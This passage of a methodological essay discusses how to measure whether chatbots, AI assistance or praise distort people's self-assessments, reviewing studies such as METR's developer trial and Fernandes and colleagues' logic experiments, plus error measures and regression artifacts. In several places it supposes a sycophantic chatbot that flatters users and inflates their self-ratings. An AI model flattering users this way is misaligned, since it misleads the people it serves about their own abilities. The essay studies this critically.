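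Empathy is valued, which in Vazire's model favours the judgment of others, but much of it is hidden from them, which favours the self. Neubauer and colleagues' results favour the self, at least among teenagers. They tested six abilities in 233 pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. For interpersonal ability, pupils read about emotionally charged situations and chose the best of four ways to handle each one. Their scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.48 with their self-ratings, but the correlation with two classmates' ratings was about zero in the younger group and 0.19 in the older one. For verbal intelligence, the classmates' ratings were somewhat more accurate than the pupils' own. *Believing in one's abilities*, an overview of this and later studies, reports much the same pattern.

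The result for interpersonal ability calls for caution, partly because the test's reliability was only 0.55 to 0.58. Pupils rated themselves directly after taking the test, which Neubauer and colleagues expected to raise the correlations, while classmates gave their ratings at the end of the session. The researchers picked the classmates at random, and the average closeness of the friendships was below the middle of a seven-point scale. A contributor to a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010) suggested that very close others are probably the best judges of internal traits that carry a value judgment, since even friends may miss such traits. Neubauer and colleagues found no sign that closer friends were better judges, but random selection left them with few close friends to examine.

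The larger difficulty is that "empathy" covers several abilities. Self-ratings were fairly accurate for choosing a good response to an upset friend, but their average correlation with nonverbal skills, such as reading feelings from a face, was 0.09, which suggests that people have almost no idea how good they are at these. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about empathetic self-knowledge depending on the test. A narrower question would be better. Two participants could talk for ten minutes, after which each writes down what the other was feeling and estimates how many of these guesses are right. The guesses can then be checked against the other person's own account, which is at least roughly correct, and neither participant needs a theory of empathy.

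### Whether "moral" has a ground truth

When a trait is vague, people can choose the standard by which they judge themselves. Psychologists usually trace this idea to Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989). Zell and Krizan illustrate it with athleticism, which people can define by the sports they are good at. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) call self-serving definitions of success "crucial" in producing inflated self-views. They mention a survey in which 94 per cent of college professors said they did above-average work.

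When people define a skill differently, each can be right to rate themselves above the others. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* describes a father who thought good driving meant caution and a grandson who thinks it means quick reactions. Suppose the father scores 8 for caution and 4 for reactions, the grandson scores 4 and 8, and each gives his own strength three times the weight of the other skill. By the father's standard, he scores 7 and his grandson 5. By the grandson's standard, the scores are reversed, so each correctly believes that he is the better driver as he defines it. Santos-Pinto and Sobel, in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, add that people also practise the skills they consider important. In their model, positive self-image increases with the number of skills a task needs and the variety of ways people combine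 them.

"Moral" is an extreme case, since a loyal person can define morality as loyalty and an honest person can define it as honesty. A chatbot that praises a user for standing by a friend also encourages the user to define morality as loyalty.

The question "How moral are you compared with other people?" may have no usable ground truth. People who agree on every fact about someone's behaviour can still disagree about how moral it was, so a researcher who picks one standard only measures how far participants share it. Ratings from acquaintances don't solve this problem. Researchers have reason to trust friends' ratings of intelligence because they can compare them with test scores, but no such test exists for morality.

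Community verdicts have the same weakness and some of their own. Forum members usually hear one side of the dispute, so a majority verdict measures what most of them think of that side's account. The choice of cases can also determine the result in advance. Cheng and colleagues used imagined disputes in which the forum had ruled against every poster, so higher self-ratings could only count as movement away from the forum's verdict. To test whether approval ever corrects people who blame themselves unfairly, a study would need disputes in which the forum sided with the poster.

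The other answer is that much of morality can be checked once somebody says which part they mean. A researcher can see whether participants return an accidental overpayment, keep a promise to come back for a second session, or lie about a die roll for money. (If the rolls are private, the researcher can only estimate how much the group lied, not identify who lied.) For a dispute, a panel could hear both parties and judge without knowing what the chatbot said. If nearly every member finds the same person at fault, it seems that person could be mistaken in feeling certain they are blameless. Participants could also define "moral" before the chat, and the researcher could check their behaviour against their own definitions.

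The second answer seems right for particular acts and the first for morality as a whole. "Insightful" falls in between. Experts can judge blind whether a user's question is more perceptive than others on the same subject, and if an idea makes a prediction, later events will help to judge it. Neither method would show that somebody is an insightful person. But *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* states that clarifying what "smart", "honest" or "a good driver" means makes people's self-assessments better calibrated and substantially reduces how far they place themselves above others. A study that finds a rise on an undefined trait should report that self-ratings rose and make no claim about calibration.

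### A true average of 50

Researchers can measure average bias without scoring anyone by asking participants what percentage of the other people in the study they would beat on a particular test. If 101 people take part and there are no ties, the true answers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. Their average is 50 regardless of what the test measures or how good the participants are. If the average estimate is 58, participants overplace themselves by eight percentage points on average.

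More than half of a group can score above its average if a few people do very badly, so a majority who claim to be above average may be right. Asking for a percentile avoids this problem because the average percentile is 50 even when the scores are skewed.

The method also works with two chatbots, as long as everyone compares themselves with all participants in both groups. With 400 people assigned at random to each chatbot, the true average percentile in either group will usually be within about two points of 50. If estimates average 58 after the sycophantic chatbot and 50 after the neutral one, praise has created an average bias of about eight points. If they average 50 and 42, praise has raised estimates by the same amount but has corrected an average underestimate.

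The second pattern is quite likely on a hard test, since Moore and Healy's participants placed themselves too low on hard quizzes. Moore and Small (2007) found that telling people accurately how they had performed made such errors worse, because they still knew little about how others had done. Accurate information about other people's performance reduced the errors. An honest chatbot could therefore worsen calibration by telling someone that they got 18 out of 20 without adding that most people got 19.

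A group's average self-estimate can be correct even when every individual's is wrong. If four people who belong at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles rate themselves at 80, 60, 40 and 20, their average bias is zero but their order is reversed. The method also needs a shared definition of the trait. The two drivers would each claim to beat the other, so their estimates would average 100 when the true average is 50, yet neither would be wrong by his own definition. And if one chatbot teaches people to do better on the test, that group's true average will be above 50. The method therefore suits a named test with a fixed set of questions, taken before the conversation. Applied to "empathy" or "morality", it would mix errors about oneself with disagreements about what those words mean.

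### When random assignment supplies the truth

People's beliefs about how AI affects their work have an unusually good ground truth, although they concern AI assistance rather than feedback about the user. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI cannot know how long it would have taken without it. But if researchers randomly choose which of many tasks allow AI, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard on average. The difference in average time then measures the effect of AI, and the researchers can compare it with what the programmers believed.

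Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this at METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. The researchers calculated

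S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

adjusting for the expected difficulty of the tasks. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. After the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers' average belief was therefore wrong by 39 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so the error could have been as small as 22 points or as large as 59.

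The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, and a researcher who looked only at these correlations would have missed that error and concluded that they judged their work rather well.

The developers reported their own times, so the ground truth was not fully independent of their beliefs. But developers who thought AI was saving them time would presumably underreport their times when using it, which would hide a slowdown.

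A worse problem was the choice of tasks. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR (2026) describes a larger follow-up, begun in August 2025, in which 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part.

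This kind of selection can make accurate people look overconfident. Suppose AI cuts a developer's time by 10 per cent on 60 tasks and by 50 per cent on 40 others of the same length. The average saving is 26 per cent. If the developer submits only the first 60 tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent. A developer who estimates 26 per cent will then seem 16 points too optimistic, even though the estimate is correct for all 100 tasks.

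The follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to reduce completion times by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable, thinks they probably understate the benefit, and believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The 19 per cent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so somebody who now says that AI saves them time may well be right.

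METR's survey of technical workers has no such check. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the trial to distrust their impressions, possibly so much that they now underestimate the benefit. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, avoided the problem of withheld tasks by choosing the tasks for their participants. Their three studies included 2,691 people and used 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers, summarising a paragraph or writing a thank-you note. In the main study of time savings, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer measured how long they took.

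| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their speed without AI well, and nearly all of their error was in predicting their time with it. They misjudged the tool, or how long it takes to write a prompt and read the answer, rather than their own ability. Like the percentile method, this comparison measures only average error, because one sample made the predictions and another did the work, so some of the 600 may have predicted their own savings perfectly.

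Yu and colleagues also compared predicted and actual mental effort, and found that people expected AI to save them more effort than it did. They measured "actual" effort by asking people to report it right after the task. There may be no better measure, since an outside judge can't tell how hard a sum felt.

In the last study, 592 people began with two tasks alone, two tasks with AI, or a personality questionnaire. Those who had used AI were afterwards less inclined to agree that easy tasks were faster to do alone. In the timed experiment, AI had made easy tasks ten seconds slower on average, so using it seems to have moved people's beliefs away from the truth. But participants answered on a scale of agreement, which can't be converted into seconds, and some of them may have been right, such as slow readers who copy and paste quickly.

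## Choosing an error measure and a control group

Researchers who have both self-assessments and true scores still have to decide how to measure the error. Many studies report the average gap between the two, but feedback that teaches people about themselves can produce the same average gap as uninformative flattery. Researchers also need a control group to estimate how wrong people would have been without the chatbot, because people already misjudge themselves.

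### Four people and two chatbots

Suppose four people belong at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles on a reasoning test. None of them knows how good they are, so each guesses 50. A discerning but rather generous chatbot then comments on their reasoning, and their self-ratings move to 40, 55, 70 and 85. Now suppose a flattering chatbot had instead paid all four the same compliments, and each had moved to 62.5.

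Write gᵢ for one person's gap, their self-assessment minus the ground truth. For n people, with Σ meaning "add up over everybody", the three common measures are

bias = (1/n) Σ gᵢ

absolute error = (1/n) Σ |gᵢ|

squared error = (1/n) Σ gᵢ².

| | Self-ratings | Bias | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 20 | 500 |
| After informative feedback | 40, 55, 70, 85 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
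| After uniform flattery | 62.5, 62.5, 62.5, 62.5 | 12.5 | 21.25 | 656.25 |

The informative chatbot cut squared error by more than half, while the flattering one raised it by almost a third. A study that reported only bias would miss this difference and find the two chatbots equally harmful.

Squared error has two parts:

squared error = bias² + variance of the gaps.

The variance measures how much the gaps differ from person to person. It was 500 before the feedback. Flattery left it at 500 and introduced a bias that added 12.5², or 156.25, to the mean squared error. Informative feedback added the same 156.25 but reduced the variance to 31.25. Uniform flattery cannot reduce the variance because it moves everyone by the same amount, so it can lower squared error only by reducing the bias of a group that underrates itself.

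These averages also don't show whose self-assessments improved and whose worsened. The informative chatbot increased the error of the person at the 40th percentile from 10 points to 15, while the flattering chatbot reduced the errors of the people at the 60th and 80th percentiles. A study that measures each person before and after the feedback can report how many became more or less accurate.

Mean absolute error is easier to interpret than mean squared error because it is in ordinary points, but one can fall while the other rises. If four people are each wrong by 10 points, their mean absolute error is 10 and their mean squared error is 100. If three are exactly right and the fourth is wrong by 30, the absolute error falls to 7.5 while the squared error rises to 225. Squared error is the better choice when one huge misjudgment does more harm than several small ones, as when somebody gives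 up a job to write novels. It also includes the test's own measurement error. A test with a standard error of 5 points adds about 25 to a group's mean squared error, but this cancels out when the researcher compares two groups that took the same test.

### Right answers and wrong ones

None of these measures isolates discrimination. The four people's self-ratings were in the right order after they used the informative chatbot, but still tied after they used the flattering one. When people state their confidence in individual answers, researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of a person's right answers above it against the share of their wrong answers above it. The AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right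 answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

AUC measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. It can't detect inflated confidence, so a study of praise needs to report it alongside bias or squared error. If someone is 90 and 70 per cent confident in two right answers, and 80 and 60 per cent confident in two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If praise adds ten points to every confidence rating, the AUC is still 0.75. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of every right answer and 98 per cent sure of every wrong one has a perfect AUC despite being very overconfident.

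The AUC also can't be calculated for people who get every question right or every question wrong. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on how people come to rely on AI assistants, participants predicted their scores on a six-question test. Only 401 of the 704 had a calculable AUC.

In the same experiment, the control group, which had no AI, underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a point on average, and people who used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53. A researcher who looked only for a rise in self-assessments relative to scores would have counted this difference as inflation, although the AI users' self-assessments were more accurate. The published averages and standard deviations imply squared errors of about 2.8 for the AI users and 3.5 for the control group. Bias did not differ significantly across the experiment's five groups, so this is not good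 evidence that AI improves self-assessment.

### Twenty logic problems, with and without ChatGPT

The law-school logic experiment that Koch relies on shows how much the choice of measure and control group matters. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 problems from the Law School Admission Test and a chat window with GPT-4o, which they had to use at least once for each problem. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The researchers were studying AI assistance and did not have the chatbot praise anyone.

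In Study 1, 246 people scored 12.98 on average and estimated their scores at 16.50. The study had no control group of its own, so the researchers compared its participants with 3,543 people whom Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths had tested without AI for a 2021 paper. Those people scored 9.45 on average. For Study 2, the researchers recruited 500 new people, gave half of them AI, and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate. The results below are from the January 2025 revision of the preprint, except for the squared errors, which are not in it.

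| Study 2 | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Squared error (calculated) | about 25 | about 38 |

AI users scored 3.6 points higher than the control group and estimated their own scores 3.5 points higher. On average, they recognised nearly all of the improvement and overestimated themselves about as much as people working alone. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in overestimation runs from roughly 0.9 points lower with AI to 0.7 points higher, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

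The squared errors follow from the preprint's t-tests. A t-test divides the average gap by its standard error, so the standard deviation of the gaps is

average gap × √n ÷ t.

The standard deviation of the errors is 3.82 × √245 ÷ 18.33 = 3.26 for AI users and 3.91 × √207 ÷ 11.81 = 4.76 for the control group. The mean squared error is therefore 3.82² + 3.26², or about 25, with AI, and 3.91² + 4.76², or about 38, without it. The preprint links to the researchers' data, from which anyone could calculate both figures exactly.

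By this measure, the AI users judged themselves better than the control group did, but much of their advantage arises because their scores were more alike. The standard deviation of actual scores was 2.44 with AI and 3.59 without it, and scores that vary less are easier to guess. If everyone had given their own group's average estimate, the squared errors would have been about 21 with AI and 28 without it. More than half of the AI users' advantage would therefore remain even if nobody knew anything about how they personally had done. Both groups would also have been more accurate this way than they were with their own estimates, which suggests that people in both groups had little insight into their own performance.

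Confidence in individual answers shows a similar pattern. AI users were about 85 per cent confident on average and got 67 per cent of the problems right, while the control group was about 75 per cent confident and got 49 per cent right. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by roughly 18 points with AI and 27 without it, if people meant their ratings as probabilities, which some probably did not. The AUCs were almost identical and not far above chance, so neither group was good at telling which of their answers were wrong.

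### The ceiling at 20

Equal overestimation in points arguably understates the problem with AI, because nobody can estimate more than 20 and AI users' actual scores were closer to that limit. In Study 1, the 22 best performers all scored 16, so they could overestimate by at most four points, while someone who scored 9 could overestimate by eleven.

Counting mistakes instead of right answers makes the two groups look less alike. AI users in Study 2 thought they had got 2.9 problems wrong but had got 6.7 wrong, so their estimate was less than half the actual number. The control group estimated 6.4 mistakes and made 10.3, so its estimate was more than 60 per cent of the actual number. The number of mistakes people expect to find may matter more than the gap in points when they decide whether to check their work again. A lawyer who expects three errors in a contract that contains seven will probably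 stop looking too soon.

Fernandes and colleagues dealt with the ceiling through a statistical model. Each person has a skill, θ, and answers a share Φ(θ) of the problems correctly, where Φ is an S-shaped curve (the cumulative normal distribution) that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The person estimates their score as if that share were

Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ).

The model treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more". A positive fitted bias, b, raises everybody's estimate. The fitted noise, σ, pulls estimates towards half marks when it is above 1, so despite its name it is not random scatter. With no bias and a noise of 1.78, someone who got 6 right would guess about 8, and someone who got 17 right would guess about 14.

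| | Bias with AI | Bias without AI | Noise with AI | Noise without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 1.78 |
| Study 2 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.53 |

Study 1 seems to show that AI doubles bias, but Study 2 doesn't reproduce this result, even after allowing for the ceiling. In Study 2 the AI users' fitted bias was slightly lower than the control group's, and the estimated probability that it was really higher was only 18 per cent.

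In both studies the noise was close to 1 with AI and well above 1 without it. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that AI removes the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. They add that AI may simply have made participants about equally skilled, leaving few weak performers to show the effect.

### How a borrowed control group misled

The difference between the two studies comes mostly from the people who worked without AI. According to the fitted model, a person in the earlier sample with the average score of 9.45 would have guessed between 10 and 11. The control group in Study 2 worked on the same problems and had almost the same average score, 9.71, but guessed 13.62. That gap of about three points is nearly as large as the overestimation that Study 1 seemed to show among AI users. Perhaps the two samples included different kinds of people,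 or the promise of a bonus changed how people answered. A researcher who borrows a control group from an old study can't tell such differences from an effect of the chatbot.

Study 2's own control group is a much better comparison, but the researchers don't report in the preprint whether they split the sample at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people in the control group and only 5 of the 250 AI users, mostly for finishing too quickly, which is easier without a chatbot to wait for. If the 43 had estimated their scores correctly on average, including them would lower the control group's overestimation from 3.9 points to 3.2, and the AI users would look 0.6 of a point worse by comparison. If the 43 had overestimated by seven points, the control group's overestimation would rise to 4.4 and the AI users would look better.

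The title of *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (*Computers in Human Behavior*) is a fair summary of its Study 2. AI raised people's scores considerably, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they still overestimated their scores by nearly four points. A bonus for accuracy didn't remove the overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues are right to worry about this, since people who use AI at work will act on such estimates.

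Aalto University's news release about the paper is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Study 2 does not support that claim, because people without AI overestimated their performance just as much, or slightly more according to the preprint. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, points out that Study 2 added the control group Study 1 lacked, but still describes AI as creating "an illusion of competence". Koch's diagram, based on Study 1, shows the gap between actual and self-assessed performance widening with AI. All three treat the AI users' overestimation as an effect of AI, but the effect should be measured as the difference between their overestimation and the control group's.

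*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites Fernandes and colleagues, apparently for this experiment, as finding almost the opposite, that AI tools can help reduce overconfidence but sometimes make self-assessments less precise. Study 2 doesn't show that either, since overestimation was nearly the same in both groups and the gaps varied less with AI.

Another of the paper's findings lacks a control group, because the control group in Study 2 did not fill in the AI literacy questionnaire and Study 1 offers no comparison for this finding either. AI users who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. Aalto University quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as calling it surprising that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who claim a good technical understanding of AI may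 also claim to be good at logic, and might have overestimated their unaided scores just as much.

### Misjudging the chatbot

Study 1 asked participants for several estimates both before and after the problems, which helps to show where the overestimation came from.

| Score out of 20 | Estimated before | Estimated after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
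| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | Not measured |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Participants overestimated their eventual score by three points before they had seen any answers from the chatbot. Working through the problems raised their estimates by only about half a point, and that increase might have come from being asked for an estimate twice. Most of the overestimation therefore came from expectations they already had.

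Participants also misjudged the AI by more than they misjudged themselves. After the task they estimated, on average, that it would have got 17.74 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Their estimates vary too widely for a 20-question test, so at least one person must have entered a number above 20, which raised the average. But the researchers divided participants into four groups by score, and two of those groups had a much narrower spread and averaged 17.7 and 18.0, so the overestimate seems to be real. 59 per cent of participants described relying on the chatbot heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who works this way is largely estimating the chatbot's score when they estimate their own.

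Participants' estimates of their unaided ability hardly changed. Before the task, they thought they would get 11.64 right without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have got 11.61. Some may have repeated their first answer for consistency, but there is no sign that they took the chatbot's successes as evidence of their own skill. A person can be badly wrong about a joint score because they think too highly of the tool, even if their opinion of themselves hasn't changed.

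An error about the tool also depends on how good the tool is. If the chatbot had solved 17 of the 20 problems and people had copied its answers, estimates of around 17 would have been almost exactly right. Dolan notes that the results come from one version of ChatGPT and could change as models improve. With a good enough model, people who still remembered GPT-4o's mistakes might underestimate their scores.

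*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment with newer models, used ten law-school problems, chosen so that GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, each got exactly five right. All 559 participants had AI help. On average, they estimated that they had got about eight right, roughly two too many. For ordinary problems of this type, eight might have been a sensible estimate, or even a low one. The researchers had good reason to include problems that the models got wrong, since participants could otherwise have copied their way to a perfect score. But if a strong model fails on half the problems, almost anyone who trusts it will look overconfident.

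The experiment also shows that overestimation can grow without any rise in self-assessment. One group saw only the AI's final answer, and another first saw the full text of its reasoning. Their average estimates were nearly the same, at 7.92 and 7.91, but their actual scores were 6.18 and 5.46, so they overestimated by 1.74 and 2.44 points. The second group overestimated more because its members did worse and did not notice. The groups also used different models, GPT-5 for the first and gpt-oss-20b for the second, so the difference may be due to the model and not to the reasoning text.

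*Explaining Too Much?* also reports several measures side by side, as more studies should. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Both groups did worse than that on average, scoring 0.289 if they saw only answers and 0.342 if they saw the full reasoning. Their AUCs, which measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, were 0.59 and 0.56 and did not differ significantly. If the researchers had measured only this, they would have found no significant difference between the groups. The experiment had no group without AI, though, so it can't show how much of the overestimation was due to AI.

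### When confidence follows the AI's

A chatbot may also change people's confidence without saying anything about them. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year, and to say how confident they were. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI, a conventional prediction program rather than a chatbot, displayed its confidence in each prediction. Its confidence averaged 80.4 per cent and it was right 80 per cent of the time, while participants working alone were right 64 per cent of the time.

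In the middle stage, participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's. They gave their own prediction and confidence on each profile before seeing the AI's, so they weren't just copying it. In the last stage, without the AI, their confidence was still closer to the AI's 80.4 per cent than at the start, though less so than in the middle stage. Confidence moved less among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

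Whether following the AI improves calibration depends on where a person starts. Suppose the AI is 80 per cent confident:

- Someone who is right 64 per cent of the time and 70 per cent confident gets worse by moving to 78, because their error grows from 6 points to 14.
- Someone equally accurate but 90 per cent confident improves by moving to 82, which cuts their error from 26 points to 18.
- Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time and only 60 per cent confident improves until they reach 75, and then overshoots.

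In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, like the first person in the list. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. So for most participants, moving closer to the AI's confidence meant moving further from their own accuracy. The AI did not flatter anybody, and its confidence was an almost perfect guide to its own accuracy, but it was not a guide to the participants' accuracy.

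Li and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They sorted each person's answers into four bands by confidence, found the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If someone gives 10 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets half right, and 30 answers at 90 per cent and gets 70 per cent right, the differences are 10 and 20 points and the weighted average is 17.5. Overconfidence in one band can't cancel underconfidence in another, as it can when measuring bias. But the measure is unreliable for small numbers of answers. With ten answers in a band, the share of right ones will often be ten points too high or too low by luck, so even a perfectly calibrated person would usually score well above zero.

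Among participants who were overconfident but less so than the AI, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors, with a correlation of −0.80 between error and distance from the AI. This is weak evidence of harm because it follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The analysis held accuracy constant, and for an overconfident person of a given accuracy, more confidence means more error and, if that confidence is below 80 per cent, less distance from the AI. The correlation would be much the same if participants' confidence had nothing to do with the AI. The correlation between accuracy and confidence is better evidence, as it fell from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. However, a correlation can lose statistical significance through a change no larger than chance would explain.

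The main weakness of Li and colleagues' study is that every participant saw the AI. People may grow more confident over 120 predictions simply through practice, and since most participants started below the AI's 80.4 per cent, that alone would bring them closer to it. Accuracy did not improve, and some participants who started above the AI became less confident, which suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation. However, people who give very high ratings usually give lower ones the next time anyway. A control group that made all 120 predictions without the AI would have shown how much confidence changes on its own. An even better test would have added a group whose AI was equally accurate but displayed 65 per cent confidence. If people's confidence follows the AI's, that group should have ended up less confident than the group that saw the original AI.

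The same problem could affect an experiment on praise. Flattering chatbots may also sound more certain than neutral ones, and users could rate themselves higher because of that certainty rather than the compliments. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the higher self-ratings to the praise. To prevent this, the neutral chatbot has to express as much confidence in its statements as the flattering one and differ only in what it says about the user.

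## Regression to the mean and related artifacts

A control group shows how much self-assessments would have changed on average without the chatbot. But many claims are about only part of a sample, such as the claim that the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, or that praise helps insecure people most. To check such claims, researchers sort people by a test score or an earlier self-rating. Both depend partly on luck, so sorting by either one creates patterns that would appear even if nobody misjudged themselves.

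### How perfect self-knowledge can look like overconfidence

Write a test score as

X = T + E,

where T is the true score, the average a person would get over many equivalent tests, and E is luck on the day. Some people at the bottom of a ranking are there because they are weak, and others partly because they guessed badly. If luck averages zero and is unrelated to skill, and both follow the bell curve, then the people who scored x have an average true score of

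m + r(x − m).

Here m is the group's average score and r is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people.

Suppose a test's reliability is 0.7. People who score 1.5 standard deviations below average have true scores that are, on average, 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 standard deviations below it. If they report their true scores exactly, they will seem overconfident by 0.45 of a standard deviation. On an IQ scale, people who scored 77.5 would put themselves at 84.25 on average, and a researcher would record an overestimate of 6.75 points even though their self-assessments were correct. People who scored 1.5 standard deviations above average would seem too modest by the same amount.

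The artifact arises because the researcher uses one score twice, first to sort people and then to calculate their errors. Bad luck both lowers a person's score and widens the gap between self-assessment and score. Even if everyone knew their own ability perfectly, a graph of the gap against the score would have a slope of −(1 − r), which is −0.3 here.

If everyone optimistically rates themselves 0.45 standard deviations above their true score, the low scorers appear to overestimate themselves by 0.90 standard deviations and the high scorers appear to be exactly right. Only the low scorers seem to lack self-knowledge, although everyone in the example has the same bias.

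### Low raters who rise without praise

Self-ratings contain noise too. Suppose they average 50 and correlate at 0.6 with a second rating. If a researcher recruits people who rated themselves at 30, their second ratings will average 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 38, even without a chatbot. That eight-point rise is as large as the one in the opening example. People who started at 70 will fall to an average of 62.

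Suppose a sycophantic chatbot then adds four points to everyone's second rating. Low raters go from 30 to 42 and high raters from 70 to 66. The chatbot had the same effect on both, but a researcher who looked only at the chatbot's users would report that praise lifted insecure people by twelve points and made confident people slightly humbler.

Random assignment removes regression to the mean from the average effect, because regression shifts both groups equally. It removes regression from the estimated effect on users who rate themselves low only if the researcher selects these users from the praised and control groups by the same rule and compares them. The rule has to use ratings from before the conversation, since praise can change who counts as a low rater afterwards.

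### Unskilled and unaware

The longest dispute about this artifact concerns the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logical reasoning and grammar, asked how they thought they had done, and divided them into quarters by score. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports that the bottom quarter on the logic test scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th on average. Kruger and Dunning argued that weak performers carry a dual burden because the skills they lack for the task are the same ones they would need to notice their mistakes.

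Writers on AI still rely on this result. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites it to support the claim that the students least capable of learning effectively are the "most confident in their approaches". But the weak students in the 1999 study were not more confident than the strong ones. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* reports that the two groups rated themselves almost the same, despite large differences in ability.

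Luck on the test can't explain a gap of 56 percentile points. If the test had a reliability of 0.7 and students knew their true rank perfectly, the bottom quarter would place themselves at about the 19th percentile, only seven points above their scores. However, the pattern could appear even if weak students knew as much about themselves as strong ones. If no student had any idea of their rank and all guessed the 68th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate their rank by the same 56 points, and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by about 20.

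"Regression to the mean" has therefore referred to two effects in this dispute, one caused by luck in the scores and the other by people's imperfect knowledge of how they did. According to the blog Replication Index, the label "has produced a lot of confusion". A better test removes the first effect but not the second, because people would still not know exactly how well they did.

### Using a second test

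In 2002, Joachim Krueger (not the Kruger of Dunning-Kruger) and R. A. Mueller argued on statistical grounds that imperfect self-knowledge and the better-than-average effect were together enough to produce the whole Dunning-Kruger pattern. When they used one test to measure skill and another to calculate overestimation, so that bad luck on one test could not affect both measures, the effect disappeared.

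Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) point out in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* that this method makes any real relationship look weaker, because scores on the second test also depend partly on luck. Krueger and Mueller's two difficult tests correlated at only 0.17, and their two easy ones at 0.56. If overconfidence really fell by 0.6 of a point for each extra point of skill, their method would have shown a fall of about 0.10 on the difficult tests and 0.34 on the easy ones. Their failure to find a relationship on the difficult tests was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

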